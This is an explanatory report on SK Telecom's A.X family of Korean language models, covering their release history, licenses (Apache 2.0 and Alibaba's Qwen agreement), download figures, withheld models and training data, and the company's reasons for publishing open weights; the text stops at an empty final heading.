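# SK Telecom's open-weight licensing of the A.X models

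## The A.X models and what SK Telecom has released

SK Telecom is South Korea's largest mobile carrier. It develops A.X (pronounced "A dot X"), a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from text to write, summarize and answer questions. The company tunes the models for Korean and for business use, and runs some of them in its phone services. Since July 2025 it has published most of the family on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models for anyone to download. The published models range from a document classifier with 149 million parameters to A.X K2, a general-purpose model with 688 billion.

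### Weights, cards and ways of training

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers count them in billions, so a "7B" model has seven billion. The count is a rough guide to a model's size and the hardware it needs.

The two largest A.X models use a design known as mixture of experts, so they use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Part of the network consists of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A.X K2 has 256 experts and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on, so it uses only 33B of its 688B parameters for a given token. This saves computation but not storage, since the whole model still has to be in memory. The model is free to download but expensive to run. On the Hugging Face page for *A.X-K2*, SK Telecom puts the files at about 647 GiB and advises at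 least 800 GiB of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), or twelve or more 80 GB cards.

A developer releases *open weights* when it publishes these numbers for download. Outsiders can then run the model on their own machines and train it further. They may not be able to rebuild it, because the developer can keep the training data and code private. *Open source AI* is a stricter standard that also requires the code and enough information about the data for others to study and recreate the model. Companies and newspapers often use the phrase loosely. In July 2025, for instance, Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Unveils Proprietary LLM 'A.X 3.1 Lite'* described a model as "fully open-sourced" although SK Telecom did not release its in-house training data. For K2, the company uses the narrower term "open weights", which is accurate because SK Telecom names the main public datasets behind the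 model but does not release the Korean text it collected itself.

Each model on Hugging Face has a *model card*, a page where the developer states the license, the intended uses and the known limits. The license text is usually in a file alongside it. The card and that file are better evidence of a model's terms than a press report, and sometimes better than the developer's other web pages. SK Telecom's *A.X LLM Series*, on the company's documentation site, lists the Apache 2.0 license for the whole family. But the card for the largest model of July 2025, SK Telecom's *A.X 4.0* (2025), lists a different license, named "qwen". The sample code on the documentation site also uses a different repository name from the one on the card, so the license listed on the site is probably a careless mistake.

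The last distinction is between training a model *from scratch* and *continual pre-training*. A developer training from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens until the model predicts text well. In continual pre-training, the developer takes a finished model, often somebody else's, and continues training it on new text. This costs much less because the existing weights already hold a lot of general knowledge. If the original model is somebody else's, however, the new one depends on that developer's work and may be subject to its license.

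SK Telecom made A.X 4.0 in this second way, by training Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a large body of additional Korean text. In SK Telecom's own tests, A.X 4.0 scored 78.3 on KMMLU, a Korean exam-style test of general knowledge, against 66.4 for the 72B version of Qwen2.5 and 72.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It scored slightly lower than the same Qwen model on a mathematics test (74.3 against 77.0) and much lower on MT-Bench, an English test of conversation (83.3 against 93.5). SK Telecom also says the model needs about a third fewer tokens than GPT-4o for the same Korean input, which makes each request cheaper for a Korean business to process.

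### The releases in order

By 2021, SK Telecom had already put three small Korean models on Hugging Face: KoBERT, which turns text into numerical features for other programs, and two text generators, KoGPT2 and the 1.2B Ko-GPT-Trinity. It last updated all three that year. A.X 3.0 immediately preceded the published A.X models, and its light version summarized phone calls in the company's assistant, A. (read "A-dot"). SK Telecom dates this use to May 2025, two months before the first A.X release.

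| Model | Date | Size | How SK Telecom trained it | License name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X 4.0 | 3 July 2025 | 72B | Continual pre-training on Qwen2.5 | "qwen" (Qwen License Agreement) |
| A.X 4.0 Light | 3 July 2025 | 7B | Continual pre-training on Qwen2.5 | Apache License 2.0 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 11 July 2025 | 7B | From scratch | Apache License 2.0 |
| A.X 3.1 | 24 July 2025 | 34B | From scratch | Apache License 2.0 |
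| A.X Encoder | 29 July 2025 | 0.149B | In-house, on the ModernBERT design | Apache License 2.0 |
| A.X 4.0 VL Light | 29 July 2025 | 7B language base | Image training on top of A.X 4.0 Light | Free for research and commercial use, by the company's announcement |
| A.X K1 | 28 December 2025 (announced) | 519B, 33B active | From scratch | Apache License 2.0 |
| A.X K2 | 29 July 2026 | 688B, 33B active | From scratch | Apache License 2.0 |
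| A.X VE | 29 July 2026 | 0.413B | From scratch | Apache License 2.0 |

A.X 4.0 came out before A.X 3.1. The first digit marks a line of development, with the 3 series trained from scratch by SK Telecom and the 4 series built on Qwen2.5. By late July 2025, a business could choose between the two. Financial News (2025) reported that the 34B A.X 3.1 reached 88% of A.X 4.0's performance on KMMLU with less than half the parameters.

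The two A.X 4.0 models came out on the same day and both descend from Qwen2.5, but only the 72B model has the Qwen license. The card for the smaller model, SK Telecom's *A.X-4.0-Light*, has the standard Apache License 2.0, a permissive license that allows commercial use. The same license appears in the file list for SK Telecom's *A.X-3.1* and on the card for SK Telecom's *A.X 3.1 Light* (2025).

The two releases of 29 July 2025 were more specialized. The encoder classifies documents of up to 16,384 tokens and does not generate text. SK Telecom uses it to sort training material for its language models by subject, difficulty and educational value. The company developed it in-house, and the model card for *A.X Encoder* lists the Apache license. SK Telecom did not release the training material with it.

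A.X 4.0 VL Light handles both text and images and is meant for material such as tables, graphs and engineering drawings. It averaged 79.4 on Korean visual tests, ahead of a 32B Qwen2.5 image model, according to Daum's *SKT unveils Korean-specialized VLM on Hugging Face*. Its language part is A.X 4.0 Light, so it also derives from Alibaba's weights. SK Telecom's announcement, *SKT, 자체 거대언어모델 기반 멀티모달·범용 문서 해석 기술 공개* (2025), states that anyone may use both this model and the encoder freely for research or commerce. That statement describes the terms but doesn't name a license, so a business should check the model's license file before relying on the announcement.

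SK Telecom (2025) unveiled A.X K1 on 28 December 2025 and presented it as a "teacher model" for smaller and more specialized ones. It has 519B parameters, about seven times as many as A.X 4.0. The company and its partners developed it in about four months for the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a government competition to build domestic models. SK Telecom's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* states that K1 is under Apache 2.0. PromptLayer's *A.X-K1*, a third-party catalogue entry, lists the same license for the Hugging Face repository and dates the repository's creation to 29 December. The technical report followed on 7 January 2026, so accounts differ on whether K1 belongs to 2025 or 2026.

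A.X K2 replaced A.X K1 seven months later. SK Telecom raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 but kept the active parameters at 33B, and trained the model on about 8.2 trillion tokens. In the company's own tests, K2 is strong in Korean and mathematics and middling elsewhere. It scored 80.5 on KMMLU-Pro, a harder Korean test, just ahead of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash (78.8) and Qwen3.5 (78.4). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 27.8, more than three times K1's 8.3 but well below the 35.9 of Kimi-K2.6, another Chinese model. It was the weakest of the seven models with a score on a web research test, which SK Telecom attributes to limited training for such tasks.

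Several companion models appeared around K2. A.X VE, the last row of the table, converts images into features that a language model can use. It produces no text, so developers have to join it to a language model for it to be of much use. In the card for *A.X VE*, SK Telecom lists the Apache license and promises that the full image-and-text model will follow "soon". On launch day SK Telecom also linked to a speech model from the game company Krafton and to its own audio model, but the page for SK Telecom's *A.X K2 ALM* then had only a description and demonstrations, and the weights were still to come. By 9 August 2026 the company had added quantized copies of K2, which store the same model at lower precision to save memory.

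K2 was still the company's newest model on 21 September 2026, when the newspaper article *SKT, 독파모 13만 다운로드로 확산 선도…업스테이지·모티프 순* (박, 2026) reported on its downloads. SK Telecom plans a successor in the range of a trillion parameters.

### What the download figures show

On 11 January 2026 SK Telecom cited downloads as a sign of interest in its models, announcing that K1 had passed 8,800 in four days. Seok, who covered the announcement for Digital Today, reported that the Hugging Face counter stood at 8,764 that day and counted the four days from the technical report of 7 January. But the repository dates from 29 December. If the files were public then, the total includes downloads from before the report, and "four days" makes the uptake look faster than it was.

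The K2 figures are much larger and harder to interpret. A copy of the model's card from 22 August 2026, about three and a half weeks after release, showed 6,757 downloads for the previous month. By early September the total had passed 99,000, and on 21 September 박 reported 135,396 downloads over the preceding 30 days. Most of the first month's downloads thus came in its last days. The increase may have come from new users or from a few automated systems that fetched the same files repeatedly, and the total does not separate the two. Many of the downloads were probably partial or repeated, since 135,396 complete copies of the 647 GiB model would have required Hugging Face to send about 94 petabytes for K2 alone.

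Even a complete download shows only that someone fetched the files, not that a business used the model or that anyone had the GPUs to run it. Download counts are also not a good measure of a model's importance. Before the A.X releases, the count for KoBERT, a small model from 2021, was 539,000, far higher than K2's has ever been.

Derivative models are better evidence of use than downloads, because making one takes work. For example, the user youngseok12 published *AX-3.1-Light-sft_v3_0*, a further-trained version of A.X 3.1 Light. K2 does not lead its Korean rivals by this measure. 박 counted 18 derivatives of Solar Open 2, a 250B model from the Korean company Upstage, and ranked it first among the models in the government project. Three were further-trained versions and 15 were quantized copies. Solar Open 2 had only 3,110 downloads in the same 30 days, about one for every 44 of K2's.

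## What the licenses of the main models allow and require

Publishing a quantized or further-trained copy of an A.X model requires a license, as does running the model for customers as a business. A.X 3.1, A.X 4.0 Light, A.X K1 and A.X K2 are under Apache License 2.0, which is free and has few conditions. The 72B A.X 4.0 is under Alibaba's Qwen License Agreement, which is free for almost everyone but has more conditions.

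### Apache License 2.0, clause by clause

The Apache Software Foundation released the Apache License 2.0 in January 2004 for software, and none of its nine clauses mentions model weights. The full text is in SPDX's public catalogue of software licenses, under *Apache License 2.0*. Lawyers have not settled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program rather than a person sets the numbers. This matters little for A.X users, because SK Telecom has given its permission either way.

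Clause 2 contains the main grant. Anyone may copy, change, distribute and sublicense the model, anywhere in the world and free of charge. The grant is perpetual and irrevocable, so even if SK Telecom deleted K2 from Hugging Face or put its next model under stricter terms, people who already have K2 could keep using it and passing on copies.

K2's license does not limit the purpose, the type of business or the number of users, so a bank or a rival phone carrier may use the model. SK Telecom similarly described K1 as a model that anyone may use commercially, modify and redistribute.

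Clause 3 lets a company run K2 without a separate license for any patents SK Telecom may hold on the model's methods, but it does not let the company use those patented methods in an unrelated model. A company that sues anyone claiming that K2 infringes its own patents loses its patent license for K2 on the day it files the suit, but keeps its copyright license.

Clause 4 imposes duties on anyone who passes on copies. A developer who uploads a quantized K2, for example, has to include the license text, state prominently that it changed the files, and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. If the original came with a NOTICE file, the developer also has to pass on its attributions. The SK Telecom repository for A.X 3.1 had a LICENSE file but no NOTICE file about two months after the upload, so that last duty did not arise there. The developer may sell the new version and put different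 terms on its own changes. It does not have to publish its training data or code. A company that runs K2 on its own servers and sends its customers only the answers distributes no copies, so it has none of these duties.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 4,077 models with permissive labels on Hugging Face. It found the complete license text in only 4.2% of them, and both the text and a valid copyright notice in 3.2%. The license file for A.X 3.1 is 12.5 kB, long enough for the full text, so SK Telecom probably included it, unlike the publishers of most models in the audit.

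The remaining clauses mostly protect SK Telecom. Clause 5 puts outside contributions under the same license unless the contributor states otherwise. Clause 6 grants no trademark rights, so a startup may state that its product runs on A.X K2 but may not sell it under SK Telecom's brand. Under clauses 7 and 8, users take the model as it is, and SK Telecom is not liable for damage unless the law requires it or the company has agreed to it in writing. Clause 9 lets a business sell its own support or warranty for the model, at its own risk.

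The missing warranty matters more for a language model than for most software, because the model was trained on other people's text. SK Telecom states in the K2 card that it reviewed each data source for its permitted scope of use, but clause 7 expressly excludes any warranty that the model does not infringe anyone's rights. If a publisher sues a business over text that K2 reproduced, the license gives that business no claim against SK Telecom.

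### Why A.X 4.0 has a different license

For the models SK Telecom trained from scratch, no earlier developer's license restricted which license it could choose. The two 4.0 models are built on Qwen2.5, so SK Telecom had to follow Alibaba's terms, which vary with the size of the Qwen2.5 model. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen2.5-LLM* lists seven sizes, five of which, including the 7B and the 32B, are under Apache 2.0. The 3B model has a research license, and the 72B model has the Qwen license.

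SK Telecom could release A.X 4.0 Light under Apache 2.0 because the model is almost certainly built on Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same license. The model card names the starting model only as "Qwen2.5", but Light has 7B parameters and the card compares it with Qwen2.5-7B. Apache 2.0 lets developers publish a modified version under the same license if they keep the original notices. SK Telecom did not have this option for its 72B model. It could have released its large model under Apache too if it had built it on Qwen2.5-32B, but that model would have been less than half the size.

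The A.X 4.0 card gives the same license name that Qwen (2024), Alibaba's model team, uses in its own 72B repository, and links to a LICENSE file in SK Telecom's repository. A business should read that file before using the model, because Alibaba's agreement allows developers to add their own terms for their modifications. The terms described below are from Alibaba's standard text of 19 September 2024, as given in AboutCode's *Qwen License Agreement 2024*, a license database entry.

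The agreement allows free use, copying, modification and distribution worldwide, including for commercial purposes. Under its best-known limit, a company that uses the model commercially in a product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users must request a separate license from Alibaba Cloud, and has no right to use the model until Alibaba Cloud expressly agrees.

Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train or improve another model, and then makes that model available, must also display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" prominently in the documentation. SK Telecom credits Alibaba in the A.X 4.0 card in slightly different words ("Built on the open-source Qwen2.5 model"), so a developer who builds on A.X 4.0 should use one of the two prescribed phrases rather than the card's wording.

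The duties on redistribution resemble those in the Apache license. Redistributors must give recipients a copy of the agreement, put a notice in changed files, and include a text file with Alibaba Cloud's copyright line.

The agreement is much stricter than Apache on breaches, lawsuits and third-party claims. Alibaba Cloud may terminate it if a user breaches any term, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. A user who sues anyone claiming that the model or its output infringes the user's intellectual property loses all rights under the agreement, whereas under Apache only a patent suit ends any rights, and it ends only the patent license. Users must also defend and compensate Alibaba Cloud if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. Apache imposes a similar duty only on businesses that sell their own warranty or support.

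Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts in Hangzhou have exclusive jurisdiction. A Korean company that downloads SK Telecom's model could therefore end up in a Chinese court if it has a dispute with Alibaba Cloud over the terms. Apache 2.0 doesn't specify a governing law or a court. The indemnity and the court clause probably matter more to a small company than the limit of 100 million users, which it is unlikely to reach.

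### Which of SK Telecom's pages to rely on

SK Telecom's documentation site lists the whole series under the Apache license, which conflicts with the A.X 4.0 model card. When it announced A.X 3.1 in July 2025, SK Telecom also described all four of its 3.1 and 4.0 models as freely available for research and commercial use. That is accurate for most companies, but the announcement didn't mention the Qwen terms, which include a user limit and a labeling requirement.

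Users should rely on the model card and the LICENSE file because both belong to the specific model they download, while the site covers several models in one line. SK Telecom also cannot waive Alibaba Cloud's conditions. Its own license to Qwen2.5-72B is non-transferable, and it may set different terms for its modified version only if it still complies with Alibaba Cloud's license. A user who relied on the Apache label would therefore be relying on SK Telecom for permission that only Alibaba Cloud can grant. A business that needs Apache terms can choose another A.X model or ask SK Telecom and Alibaba Cloud for a written answer to keep on file.

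SK Telecom put the Qwen license on the page where people get the model, so the wrong line on another website does not mean that the company broke Alibaba's terms.

Mistakes of this kind are common and tend to make a license look looser than it is. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licenses across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the developers dropped restrictive terms by putting a permissive license on the result. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that permissive licenses survive the whole supply chain 95.1% of the time, while every category of license that carries obligations survives less than 7% of the time. Someone who finds a further-trained A.X 4.0 under an Apache label should therefore trace it back to Qwen2.5-72B before relying on the label.

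### Three users compared

Three imaginary users show how much the choice of model matters. The entries for A.X 4.0 assume that SK Telecom's LICENSE file contains Alibaba's standard text.

| User | A.X 4.0 (Qwen agreement) | A.X 4.0 Light or K2 (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with 2 million monthly users | Free, no approval needed; label if it offers a model it has trained further | Free, no approval needed |
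| Platform with 120 million monthly users | Needs a license from Alibaba Cloud first | Free, no approval needed |
| Lab that publishes a new model trained on the outputs | Free, but the new model needs the Qwen label | Free, no label |

The startup can use any of the three models without asking permission. If it runs A.X 4.0 Light or K2 on its own servers, it does not have to mention the license. Its obligations are less clear with A.X 4.0, because Alibaba's conditions also cover making the model available "as part of a product or service". The startup's customers receive only the model's answers, so it may have no obligations to them, but adding the agreement and the copyright line to its documentation takes little effort. If it trains A.X 4.0 further on its own data and sells access to the result, it should also display the label.

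A platform that exceeds the user limit must get Alibaba Cloud's consent before it uses A.X 4.0 commercially. Alibaba Cloud is free to refuse, and the agreement sets no price and no deadline for an answer. It also doesn't define "product or service", so a platform that adds the model to one little-used feature would be unwise to count only that feature's users. Few Korean companies will need consent. South Korea has about 52 million people, so a service needs a large foreign audience to pass the limit, and SK Telecom reported just over 10 million subscribers to its own assistant, A., when it announced K1. A platform over the limit can avoid the consent requirement by using A.X 4.0 Light or K2.

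The lab's obligations depend on what it takes from A.X 4.0. If it only trains its own small model on A.X 4.0's answers, the new model contains none of Alibaba's weights, but the lab must still display the label because that duty also covers outputs. In *Question*, a Hugging Face discussion thread about this clause, the user misdelivery asked whether such a model must also be under the Qwen license, giving the example of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Apache-licensed model, trained on outputs from Qwen2.5-72B. According to the reply, the label is required but the Qwen license is not, and the small model's own license still applies. The account that closed the thread also uploaded the license file to Qwen's 72B repository, so the reply probably reflects the Qwen team's view. However, a forum post would not bind a court in Hangzhou.

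The lab does not have to display a label when it uses outputs from A.X 4.0 Light or K2, because Apache 2.0 has no rules about outputs. If the lab instead continues training the weights, it makes a modified version and has to follow the redistribution rules of the weights' license.

### Usage requests and safety after release

In the "Out-of-Scope Use" section of the K2 card, SK Telecom warns against relying on the model as the sole or main basis for medical, employment, legal, law-enforcement and similar decisions. It also asks users not to produce unlawful content or targeted disinformation, impersonate real people or organizations, bypass the model's safety behavior to cause harm, or process personal data without a lawful basis.

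Users have no duty under the license to follow the requests SK Telecom lists in K2's model card. Apache 2.0 has no clause on acceptable use, and SK Telecom presents K2 in the same card as an Apache release for research and commercial use, with no added conditions. Someone who uses K2 to write disinformation goes against the company's wishes but keeps the license. Ordinary laws on fraud, defamation and personal data apply to that person with or without the card. SK Telecom could have made its list binding by choosing another license, as Meta did for its Llama models.

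The older A.X 4.0 has stronger terms against misuse. The Qwen agreement requires users to comply with applicable laws, so unlawful use is a breach, and Alibaba Cloud may end the license in response. SK Telecom does not have that power, and Alibaba Cloud would have to learn of the misuse before it could act.

The public's main protection after K2's release is the training SK Telecom gave the model beforehand. The company trained it on examples of safe behavior, then used adversarial tests and reinforcement learning that rewarded safe and useful answers over blanket refusals. SK Telecom acknowledges that this reduces unsafe outputs but does not eliminate them, and that hostile prompts may still draw out harmful content. It judged bias as one of nine aspects during the safety training but did not measure it separately, and it leaves that test to the businesses that deploy the model. Apache 2.0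 also permits anyone who has the weights to train K2 further until it stops refusing requests.

SK Telecom also gives an email address, a.x@sk.com, for reports of vulnerabilities, harmful outputs, suspected misuse and copyright claims. A report can help the company correct the files on Hugging Face or train a safer successor, but the company cannot repair or switch off copies that other people run, or see how they use them. If K2 were available only through SK Telecom's own servers, the company could monitor requests and close an abuser's account.

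## Models and data that SK Telecom kept back or restricted

SK Telecom has not published A.X K2 Light, a smaller relative of K2 with about 20B parameters, but runs it in its own products and supplies it to partners. Like K2, Light is a mixture-of-experts model. It uses eight of its 128 experts for each token, so about 3B parameters are active per token.

### A.X K2 Light

By the K2 launch on 29 July 2026, SK Telecom had built a light version of K2 into its A. assistant, where K2-based features suggest appointments and tasks from phone calls and summarize notes. It also supplied a light version to SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same corporate group, for internal tools that help employees draft documents and manage information.

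Soon after the launch, the user aquilesfd asked on K2's Hugging Face page where Light was, and said that few recent models had its size and design. SK Telecom replied that it had developed Light "primarily for internal use and partner integrations". It had no plans to open the model "at this time", but promised to keep the demand for smaller models in mind. The reply is undated, but it was on the site by 13 August.

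In the K2 card, SK Telecom asks businesses that want a lightweight version to write to a.x@sk.com. It gives no price or terms of use for Light there, so a company has to negotiate to learn them.

SK Telecom has not explained why it treats Light differently from its earlier small models. It released two 7B models, A.X 4.0 Light and A.X 3.1 Light, under Apache 2.0 in July 2025, so it has no general policy of keeping small models private. A likely reason is that Light is the easiest model for it to sell. In *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨*, 안 (2026) reported that Kim Tae-yoon, who leads the company's model development, recommended that businesses use a large model for difficult tasks and a light model for simple ones, to balance cost and performance. A business that follows this advice can download the large model, but it has to ask SK Telecom for the new light one or use the older 7B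 models from 2025.

### Speech and image models related to Light

SK Telecom and its partner Krafton, a game company, presented two speech models and an image model alongside K2. Only one of the three came with weights. Both speech models contain Light, and the image model probably does too, judging by its name and size.

| Model | Size | Weights | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 Raon-Speech (Krafton) | 21B | Published 29 July 2026 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
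| A.X K2 ALM (SK Telecom) | 22B | Promised "soon" on 29 July; no date given by 28 August | "h-research" |
| A.X K2 VL Light-Preview (SK Telecom) | 21B | Announced 29 July without a download link | None stated |

Raon-Speech understands and produces speech in Korean and English. Krafton's *A.X K2 Raon-Speech*, the model's card, describes how the company joined Light to a speech encoder and an audio codec that it had trained itself. Krafton first trained the speech parts while leaving Light unchanged, then trained the whole model together, so the published weights contain an altered version of Light. It also used the original Light as a teacher during training, which probably kept the two fairly similar. Raon-Speech can answer written questions in writing, so researchers can use it to study a model similar to Light, which SK Telecom has not released.

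Krafton licenses the model under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons license that lets people copy, share and adapt the model for non-commercial purposes if they credit Krafton. Unlike Apache 2.0, the license grants no patent rights. Krafton recommends the model for research and non-commercial prototypes. The download also includes program code for Light that remains under Apache 2.0, so a startup could reuse the code in a product but would need separate permission to use the weights there. Krafton doesn't need permission, and it plans to use the model for conversations between players and AI in its games.

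Money Today's *Krafton Unveils Top-Ranked Korean Performance Voice AI Model* (2026) described the release as "open-sourced". That is wrong even in the looser, everyday sense, because the license restricts commercial use, which is what most companies would want the model for. The restriction is also awkward for a model that received public funding, as Krafton acknowledges in the model card that it did.

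SK Telecom may not have asked for the restriction. Krafton had already used CC BY-NC 4.0 for a speech model that does not contain Light (Krafton, *Raon Speech 9B*, 2026), so the license may be Krafton's usual choice. It still suits SK Telecom, because it prevents other companies from using Krafton's release as a free commercial substitute for Light.

To build its own speech model, ALM, SK Telecom trained only the speech parts and left Light unchanged so that the model's written answers would stay the same. If it publishes ALM's full weights, it will therefore also publish the original Light, which it told aquilesfd it had no plans to do. It could publish only the speech parts, or publish the full weights under a license that restricts businesses from using Light.

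The card listed an "h-research" license for ALM but did not set out its terms. This is not a standard license, and no public text of it seems to exist. The name suggests that SK Telecom would permit only research, but it is unclear whether a company's internal tests would count as research or whether users could share modified copies. Until SK Telecom publishes the text, businesses cannot safely assume that they have the right to use ALM commercially. The user hyunw55 asked in *Estimated timeline for model weights release?* when the weights would be released, and had received no answer by 28 August 2026.

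VL Light-Preview handles images as well as text, and SK Telecom suggests it for receipts, academic papers, legal documents and diagrams of industrial piping. The launch announcement included download links for K2 and its companions, but not for this model. SK Telecom did release the image encoder, A.X VE, and promised a full image-and-text model called A.X VLM, without stating its license. The encoder was trained with an unpublished in-house language model, so outside developers have to use it with a different one, which SK Telecom warns may require further adaptation.

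### Hardware needs and quantized copies

The difference in size between K2 and Light affects who can use them. K2 needs at least 800 GiB of GPU memory, and SK Telecom tested it on four Nvidia B300 cards with 275 GiB each. Older GPUs cannot use K2's 8-bit numbers directly, so the software expands the weights to 16 bits and needs about 1.4 TB. Raon-Speech has about 42.4 GB of weights, which fit on a single 80 GB card. Krafton supplies server settings for a card of about 96 GB, and these limit each exchange to 4,096 tokens. One card is enough to try Raon-Speech, but perhaps not to run a busy service with long conversations.

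Light would need even less memory, about 40 GB for its weights at 16 bits per parameter and about 10 GB at four bits. The user aquilesfd expected models of this kind to run well with 6 to 8 GB of GPU memory. That is plausible if the computer keeps the remaining weights in ordinary memory, because Light uses only about 3B parameters for each token. A small business could then run Light on a good desktop computer, whereas K2 needs a server that few small businesses own.

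As part of its support for startups, SK Telecom gives three of them, in marketing, commerce and finance, access to a hosted copy of K1 through an API. The license already allowed them to download K1 for free, but they presumably preferred the API because hosting a 519B model is expensive.

Quantization reduces this burden without requiring a smaller model, though it can make the answers slightly worse. SK Telecom has become more generous with quantized copies. In the K1 card, which a third-party catalogue reproduces, the company told businesses to email a.x@sk.com for "lightweight or quantized versions". It mentions only lightweight versions in the corresponding passage of the K2 card.

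SK Telecom developed three quantized versions of K1 with South Korea's defense ministry, and the two plan to deploy them across the army, navy, air force and marines. The military wants to run AI on closed networks with limited equipment, so that secret data stays on its own systems. SK Telecom also intends to supply K2, according to 안.

Apache 2.0 allows anyone to quantize K1, so a company with enough hardware and skill could make its own quantized version without asking SK Telecom, which withheld only the versions it had finished itself. Nobody can make Light by quantizing K2, because Light is a separate model with its own weights. A company could train a small model on K2's answers, but that would take far more work and would not reproduce Light.

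After a user asked for a copy of K2 in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format, SK Telecom promised one for August and released it that month. 서 (2026), in *SKT, 'A.X K2' 경량화 모델 무료 배포…"AI 생태계 활성화 기여 목적*, reported on 11 August that the free copy runs on four Nvidia B200 GPUs instead of eight.

The model card, *A.X K2 NVFP4*, shows that SK Telecom stored only the experts at four bits, keeping most other parts at eight bits and a few at sixteen. The model still has all 688B parameters. The card puts the memory saving at about half, while 박 (2026), in *SKT, ‘A.X K2’ 구동 문턱 낮춘다…메모리 43% 절감*, gives a more exact 43%, from about 646 GB to 370 GB. The number of GPUs falls by more than the memory because the original model nearly fills four B200 GPUs, leaving too little room to process requests. Not every user will save half the hardware, since the number of GPUs needed also depends on how many people use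 the model at once and how long their documents are.

SK Telecom says the quantized copy performs about as well as the original, but its published evidence is narrow. The copy found every planted fact in a test of very long documents, but a model can pass this test and still lose some skill in reasoning or coding. A business should compare the two versions on its own tasks before switching.

The company also prepared a copy of K2 in GGUF, a file format for running models on a single machine, including in ordinary memory. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 GGUF* provides a single 345 GiB file for llama.cpp, a free program that runs models with or without a GPU. The official version of llama.cpp did not yet support K2, so users had to build a modified version first. K2 can be tested this way on a powerful workstation, but 박 points out that an ordinary PC or laptop is still far too small.

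Two other free downloads make K2 faster rather than smaller. EAGLE3, a helper model of about 3B parameters, predicts the next few words, which K2 then checks together. DSpark predicts words at several positions at once. Both helpers and both quantized copies are under Apache 2.0. Even the smaller quantized copy is almost nine times the size of Raon-Speech, so neither copy replaces Light for a company with one GPU.

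### The training data

SK Telecom has also kept back an important part of K2's training data. In the K2 card, it calls the roughly 1.37 trillion tokens of Korean web text it collected with its own crawler, a program that gathers pages automatically, proprietary and does not release them. The same applies to the text it extracted from PDFs and to its synthetic data, which AI models generate for training.

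Korean made up 15.4% of the first and largest stage of K2's training, or just under one trillion tokens. Even if the later stages had the same share, the total would be about 1.26 trillion, less than the crawl alone, so SK Telecom probably discarded part of what it had collected. The withheld text is still important despite its small share, because K2 is strongest in Korean and mathematics. Outsiders can get much of the English text and code from public Nvidia datasets that SK Telecom names, but they would have to assemble most of the Korean text themselves.

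SK Telecom chose to keep its web crawl private, although publishing it might also have caused copyright problems, since other people wrote the pages. The company has less choice over the text it licensed, because its contracts allow it to train on that text and publish the resulting model but forbid it to share the text itself.

Users have to trust SK Telecom's account of how it handled this material. The company reports that its crawler followed websites' instructions for crawlers, and that it replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. It keeps an internal record of the source of every dataset but does not share it, so outsiders cannot check whether K2 was trained on a particular newspaper's articles or on questions from a Korean test.

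SK Telecom does disclose a good deal about its method. It started with about 16.2 trillion tokens and trained K2 on 8.2 trillion, in three stages that moved from general knowledge to harder reasoning and then to long documents. It scored documents for educational value and difficulty, and set different standards for different subjects. The technical report gives a total of about 8.5 trillion tokens including later fine-tuning, compared with about ten trillion for K1, according to 서 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 독파모 2차 나선 SKT 'A.X K2'…성능 향상 비결은 데이터 '옥석 가리기'*. An SK Telecom official told 서 that selecting data this way had improved the model. The selection may have helped, but K2 also had a new design and more parameters than K1, so comparing the two does not show how much.

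SK Telecom could have kept its crawl private and still met the open source AI standard, which does not necessarily require releasing the data. K2 falls short because SK Telecom lists the main public datasets but omits a number of smaller sources, and the model card links to code for running the model but not for training it. K1 falls further short because the reproduced card has no section on training data and links only to code for running the model.

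## Why SK Telecom opened its models, and what the national project asked for

SK Telecom's stated reasons for publishing the A.X models have changed. In July 2025 the company spoke mainly about business customers. After it joined the government's competition, it spoke more about Korea's AI industry as a whole. In August 2026 an official added that openness improves SK Telecom's own models.

### The company's reasons

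On 3 July 2025, the day it released A.X 4.0, SK Telecom argued that Korean companies needed a model they could run themselves. According to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Open-Sources Korean-Language Specialized A.Dot LLM, "Available for Enterprise Use"*, it planned to let customers install the model on their internal servers, which would ease their worries about data security. Companies could also build derivative models. Kim Jiwon, head of the company's AI Model Lab, wanted A.X to become "the optimal model for the domestic business environment". The commercial motive is believable because a customer can test a free model before paying SK Telecom to install and adapt it.

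By 28 December 2025, SK Telecom was describing a national purpose for K1. It planned to release the model to companies across Korea's AI ecosystem and provide an API so they could build AI agents with it. It also expected Korean chipmakers to test their processors on a model of K1's size. Kim Tae-yoon, head of its Foundation Model Office, described the work as part of "AI for Everyone", a government slogan.

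The same announcement included a promise to disclose some of the training data, but the in-house text used to train K2 is still private. On Hugging Face, at least, SK Telecom has shared models much more readily than data.

SK Telecom gives a more practical reason in the K2 card, without attributing it to a named person. It intends the model to enable "controllable, self-hosted AI adoption" in Korean industry, government and academia, and presents this as part of the state project. An organization needs a copy of the weights to host a model itself, but SK Telecom could supply that copy under a private contract, as it does with A.X K2 Light. The need for self-hosting therefore doesn't explain why the company gives the weights to everyone for free.

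On 11 August 2026, an unnamed SK Telecom official told 서 that the more people use a model, the more feedback the company can use to make it easier to use, so a livelier AI ecosystem leads to a better A.X. The official also expected this to raise productivity at SK Telecom, its sister companies and its customers.

The argument is plausible, but the effect is probably modest. SK Telecom cannot see what people do with K2 on their own machines, so it learns only from those who write to it or post in public. One example is the request for a 4-bit copy of K2, which the company met within weeks. It can learn far more from its own assistant and from group companies, neither of which requires a public release.

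### What the project gives its teams

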